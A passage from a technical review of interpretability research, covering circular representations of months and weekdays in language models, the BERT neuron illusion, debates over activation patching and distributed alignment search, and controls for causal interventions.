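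√(λ_1/6) · ( cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12) )

and the twelve months lie on a circle.

For example, suppose the entry is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with each month of separation. Then λ_1 is 1.98, λ_2 is 0.98 and λ_3 is 0.61. After centring, the circle accounts for 44% of the variance, and the next pair of waves, which completes two cycles a year, accounts for 22%. PCA also produces waves from a random walk for similar mathematical reasons, but here the calendar order comes from the text, not from the order in which researchers list the points.

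Real text fits the assumption fairly well. Storan and colleagues treat the months as the simplest case of their theory of group-invariant statistics, in which certain changes (here, shifting every month by the same interval) leave the table the same. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the average for each interval predicted the entries for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. Successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart on the first plane, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees apart on the second, where it predicts 60. The months' positions on the two planes matched the predictions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels. The shuffled value is well above zero, probably because they rotated each plane to fit before comparing.

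### Removing the sentences with two months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test in these terms, but they actually edited the table instead of the text. In a table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, they set every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when fitting the components, because it is also a verb.)

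Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the table still contains the time of year without any pairs of months. A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a table of the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. According to the theory, the circle is so robust because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the blanked part of the table stays at twelve by twelve.

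Deleting the actual sentences would be a harder test, because those sentences also contain some of the evidence that links months to seasonal words. The result depends on compression too. If the vectors had enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, they would also reproduce the blank entries, and the circle would disappear.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show the effect of compression directly. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress these lists into a narrow layer and reconstruct them. When the narrow layer had 1,000 dimensions, the weights for the months formed a circle. "December" lay near "Christmas", so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. As the researchers widened the layer, the circle vanished and the months'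 weights became orthogonal.

Their simplest baseline involves no network at all. PCA on the twelve columns of raw data for the months already gave a circle.

Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo a fixed number, showing it each pair only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The numbers still formed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for the task. When they kept only the directions that encode these sines and cosines, accuracy was 94%, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 3%. Circles that come from correlations can look the same in a plot as circles the network uses to compute, so telling them apart requires checking how they arose and how the network uses them.

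### Moving the day inside the model

To find out whether models use their calendar circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a circle can exist without supporting calendar arithmetic.

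For the two larger models, the researchers took the activations at the day or month token and kept the five leading principal components. They fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle. In each intervention, they moved the activation to another day's place and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They measured the effect on the logits, the scores a model converts into next-token probabilities. In early layers, the intervention favoured the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did.

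Two dimensions therefore carry nearly all the information about the day that the model needs. The role of the days' calendar order is less clear, because the probe can also fit circles with the days in other orders fairly well. Seven points span at most six dimensions around their centre, so if the five components reflected only the day, a probe on them would capture, on average, five sixths of the variance of a circle with the days in random order. Repeating the intervention with a circle fitted to shuffled days would show how much the order contributes.

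An experiment with the SAE's plane partly answers this objection, because a probe that starts from two dimensions can't rearrange the days. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the day on that plane put the new answer's logit ahead of the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When the researchers applied both probes to layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect.

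Feucht and colleagues found that the circle's role probably ends at the month's own token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle of months is present there in every layer, and the model combines the month with the number later, at the last token of the question. Interventions at that last token could already change the answer after layer 18, but no reliable circle for the answer appeared until layers 22 to 25.

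The researchers then copied the model's intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, which both correspond to September and would therefore share one position on a twelve-month circle.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also use circles, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. The circles in Engels's experiments may therefore represent the starting month, while the model uses other circles to add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps in time, so the mechanism could differ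 in other models or for questions such as "four months before July".

### Seven positions or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days lay at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* later reported that moving activations along a curve through the average activations for the seven days shifted probability smoothly from each day to the next.

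Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve and tested whether the stretches between the days mean anything. For natural text, they used 16-token web excerpts ending in a weekday. They found the plane of the ring with 16,879 excerpts and projected another 32,799 onto it. At first the gaps between days looked filled in, because points for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

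The researchers then made seven versions of every excerpt, identical except for the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. Subtracting the average removes any shift that the context gives all seven days alike. It would not remove a rotation, so contexts that moved every day towards the next one would still have been visible.

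A second set of experiments measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at different places on the ring. The researchers changed the layer 2 activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect near the end of the network. The table gives the sensitivity at points between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
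|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, equal steps along the ring have little effect near a day and a large effect between days, so the output changes almost in jumps, whereas a continuous ring should give ratios near 1. The difference in effect is much smaller for other directions, and GPT-2 XL shows little of it. Excluding weekday names from Llama's output weakened the seven peaks in sensitivity but did not eliminate them.

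This also explains the smooth changes in the manifold-steering experiments, which intervened at layer 28 of 32. The model converts positions almost directly into probabilities this close to the output, so a point between Monday and Tuesday gives some probability to each. Moving the weekday's activation at layer 2 on the same questions changed the probabilities in steps.

But sensitivity is only indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably low sensitivity indicates where natural activations occur. A weekday token is also always one of seven words, so an early layer would probably not produce anything between them. Moving between two unrelated words in the same way would show whether the jumps have anything to do with weekdays.

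Clock times provide a more direct test, because a continuous ring could represent the time of day in the space between days. In sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Changing the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction off the ring that separates late from early moved the prediction by one to two hours. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are therefore real but probably don't encode the time.

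A point between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the balance between the two days. As the balance became more even, the activations moved inwards, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre. They stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days, the "spoke" of the paper's title. Five other ways of wording the uncertainty gave the same pattern. But the spokes for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, and a continuous ring would matter most for those pairs.

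The experiments suggest that weekdays are represented as seven separate positions rather than a continuous ring, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. The positions are in calendar order, and distance from the centre appears to reflect certainty. There is less evidence for other models, and weekdays are an easy case for separate positions because there are only seven days. Colours would be a better test of whether any such ring is continuous.

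### Two readings of an inherited shape

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire see shapes like these as essential to understanding neural networks. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, they call the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". They accept that the month circle comes from regularities in text but don't regard this as an objection. In their view, data reflect a structured world, and a network trained on the data acquires some of that structure and then uses it in its computations.

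Their main example is a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Its activations form a curved string ordered by the car's position. Moving an activation along the string moves the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the string produces garbled images or makes the car jump. This is a stronger case for a continuous curve than weekdays are, because a car can be anywhere between two positions. The word "abundant" is harder to reconcile with the search by Engels and colleagues, who found only a few interpretable shapes and could not say whether their method had missed others.

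The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the opposing argument. Suppose that every input to a network is a pair of numbers (x, y), and that all the pairs lie on a complicated curve. The network may treat x and y as unrelated and never use the curve, but the curve will still appear in its activations, because they are transformations of the inputs. The post therefore distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model, and argues that one layer's activations are not enough to tell them apart. It acknowledges that interventions give some evidence about whether a model uses a feature, and that its argument is not decisive.

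The two sides agree that a shape can come from the data and that interventions matter, but they disagree about how much weight to give a shape before anyone has intervened. The results of Feucht and colleagues, many of whom work at Goodfire, support both sides. The month circle was a poor guide to how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, as the Apollo post would lead us to expect, but the model does use other circles to compute the sum. To find those circles in use on month questions, Feucht and colleagues first located the computation with interventions and only then examined the geometry there.

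## Neurons and subspaces that only seemed to carry a concept

Using interventions to locate a computation before studying its geometry works only if the interventions are reliable. An intervention can change a network's output exactly as expected, but through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An older method, inferring what a neuron represents from the inputs that activate it most, can mislead even more easily.

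### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the language model BERT. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, treated each number as a neuron, and read the ten sentences with the highest values.

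The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what particular songs mean. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates, and in the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have come away with a clear but wrong description of the neuron.

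To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

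Random sentences are a misleading control here. Random directions did just as well as neurons, so the gap between 80% and 14% does not show that neurons have meanings. Testing on a second dataset also exposes the problem, because the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the kinds of sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. Within a collection, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

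A few unusual sentences made this worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But removing the most distant 10% did not eliminate the illusion.

BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. The researchers split each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. A random ordering of the groups would show such a trend 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 orderings). Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed one, and 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections. If the collections were independent, only about 0.5% would show a trend in all four, and only an eighth of those would have the same direction each time. Most of the 1.9% had the same direction in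 all four. These trends are therefore real, but with so many sentences even a tiny trend can be steady.

### Patching a single direction

Top-activating sentences show only what a direction correlates with. Activation patching tests its effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as a layer.
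2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably carries information about the landmark. To test a single direction v of length one, researchers replace only the activation's coordinate along v:

patched activation = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

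where a_A is the saved activation and a_B the one being changed.

This can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so the network simply returns x. The first unit is causally disconnected: it varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second is dormant: it could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal.

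We can now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant units and leaves out the third. The coordinate along v is 5/√2 for x = 5 and 1/√2 for x = 1, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch has worked perfectly on a direction that the network does not use. Patching the first unit alone would change nothing because the output ignores it, and patching the second alone would change nothing because it is zero for both inputs. Together, the first supplies the difference between the inputs and the second passes it to the output. (The effect needs only these two units. The third gives the network something to do.)

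### Name position in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal.

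The MLP of layer 8 lies between them and contributes little to this task. It expands its input to 3,072 numbers and compresses the result back to 768. The compression necessarily discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, which leaves many possible disconnected directions.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction to patch that produces a desired change in output. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name (in log-odds) that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

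| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the compression passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the compression ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
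| Only the part of it that the name-reading heads receive | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The learned direction there kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name-reading heads can't receive. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer.

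The most convincing control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and left the rest of GPT-2 intact. The search then found a direction with an even larger effect. So the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned, only its position between components that pass information about the names.

### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. The group includes developers of distributed alignment search.

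They begin with the three-unit network. Removing the part of a direction that the output ignores was supposed to expose illusions, but they report that it also makes the third unit, which does carry the signal, look like an illusion. The remaining part of that unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample relies on a vector with length less than one. The original code rescales such vectors to length one, which removes the shortfall, although the footnote that mentions the rescaling says it makes the shortfall larger. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is exactly 5. Even with rescaling, the check doesn't work in the toy network. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it leaves the same rescaled vector, and the illusory direction passes too. The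 check can be informative only for layers with many outputs, such as GPT-2's MLPs.

Their objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. GPT-2 solves about 92% of the name problems, so they interpret a patch that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. The percentage of preference removed can also mislead, because a model that moves from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence has lost about half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues defended this measure in their original paper. They argued that several components often share a task, so one that removes almost half the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

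Makelov and colleagues also fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and used it to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only encode "return the other prompt's answer", and that a proper test would fit one direction on many facts and evaluate it on others. That criticism seems right, but the experiment still helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

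The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and flipped 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. But the groups disagree about what a successful patch in an otherwise inactive layer would mean. Wu and colleagues would regard it as interesting evidence of latent causal structure, such as two subspaces that both carry the name position but normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is probably uncommon, and the random-weight result supports their view.

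"Illusion" is a fair description if the question is whether GPT-2 uses the direction on ordinary sentences, but the direction is a real property of the network when considering what the layer could be made to do. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the original paper published at the ICLR conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the word "illusion".

### When the alignment map does the work

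Distributed alignment search usually tests a whole algorithm, such as "check which name is repeated, then give the other one". An alignment map translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers swap one variable between two inputs, translate the result back into activations, and measure interchange accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, so it can only find variables stored along straight directions.

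Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is uninformative, because under a few further assumptions any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that produces that answer.

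In these experiments, flexible maps succeeded even when the network couldn't solve the task. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, interchange accuracy on the name task was close to 100% for a 410-million-parameter language model before and throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. When the map was a rotation, interchange accuracy followed the model's actual performance much more closely.

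Testing on held-out inputs exposes some of these false alignments. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, but new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem. Something similar happens with powerful probes, but here the excess capacity is in the tool that performs the intervention.

Rotations can pass stricter checks. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when either may contain a negation. The proposed algorithm detects whether there is a negation, compares the key words, and reverses the result if there is.

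| Condition | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, proposed algorithm | 0.95 (best of three runs; the others were 0.87 and 0.89) |
| BERT with random weights | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled answers | 0.51 |
| Trained BERT, random variables | 0.50 |
| Trained BERT, random final classifier | 0.95 |
| Trained BERT, random classifier and top layer | 0.68 |

These are good results for one task, but the post acknowledges that the wrong algorithms were obviously wrong. Rotations can also find apparent structure in random networks. In a test by the method's developers, accuracy on an untrained network rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was very wide.

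Full randomization also can't detect the problem in GPT-2's MLP. A dormant route works only if later layers can use the signal it delivers, which they can't in a completely random network. The appropriate null model randomizes only the layer under test and keeps the rest of the trained network.

### Activations the network never produces

Patching a dormant direction works by giving it a value it never takes on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat this as a general problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced activations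 in real models that differed measurably from natural ones. The interventions on weekday circles, which set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, probably also produce unnatural activations.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Two inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network answers "A" if any of three units is positive:

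- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

On natural inputs, u₁ detects the first A and u₂ the second, while u₃ is always zero. A common intervention to turn a B into an A adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5. The answer changes to "A", but only because of u₃, which no natural input activates.

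Moving activations outside their natural distribution isn't always harmful. If a change has no effect on later computation, it can't affect the answer, so it doesn't undermine a claim about the output. But a patch that looks harmless on one set of prompts can cause errors on another, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to identify the harmful cases. They propose learning the alignment with a penalty that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data, the penalty also made alignments transfer better to new classes.

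### More than one explanation can fit

A circuit is a set of components thought to perform a task. Grant and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024) and Wang and colleagues for testing circuits on three criteria: faithfulness (the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour), completeness (it includes everything relevant) and minimality (it includes nothing unnecessary). The learned direction in GPT-2's MLP shows why a single successful patch isn't enough to establish these. The patch shows that a component can influence the answer, but minimality requires that the circuit work less well without that component.

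Even when one circuit or algorithm passes a test, others may pass it too. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many different algorithms can be aligned with the same network. High interchange accuracy for one algorithm is therefore not evidence against another unless researchers have tested both. Wu and colleagues note the same ambiguity in the three-unit network. Its calculation can be written as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, so more than one direction can be said to carry the input.

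### Controls for an intervention

An intervention is good evidence that a network uses a structure if the effect survives controls for the other ways of producing it.

| Control | What it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new names, wording and sources | An alignment that memorized its training inputs | Flexible maps failed on new names |
| Fit the same method to shuffled answers and plausible rival algorithms | A method that can fit almost anything | Rotations scored 0.51 on shuffled answers |
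| Randomize only the layer under test | An effect that needs nothing the layer learned | A random MLP gave a larger effect |
| Patch the whole component, and remove the part that later layers ignore | A dormant route | GPT-2's MLP: −8% and 13.5%, against 46.7% |
| Compare patched activations with natural ones, including which units become active | A route that natural inputs never use | u₃ in the small example |

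No single control is enough. The BERT alignment passed the randomization checks, but those checks can't detect a dormant route. Patching a whole component can also miss a real signal if two parts of the component cancel each other out or if another component compensates. A direction in the residual stream is a safer target than one inside an MLP, because information from earlier layers at that position can't bypass the residual stream.

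To show that the shape itself matters, researchers should also move activations by the same distance within the same subspace, once along the proposed curve and once off it, and check that only the movement along the curve has the predicted effect. Without this control, the intervention supports only the claim that the network uses the subspace.
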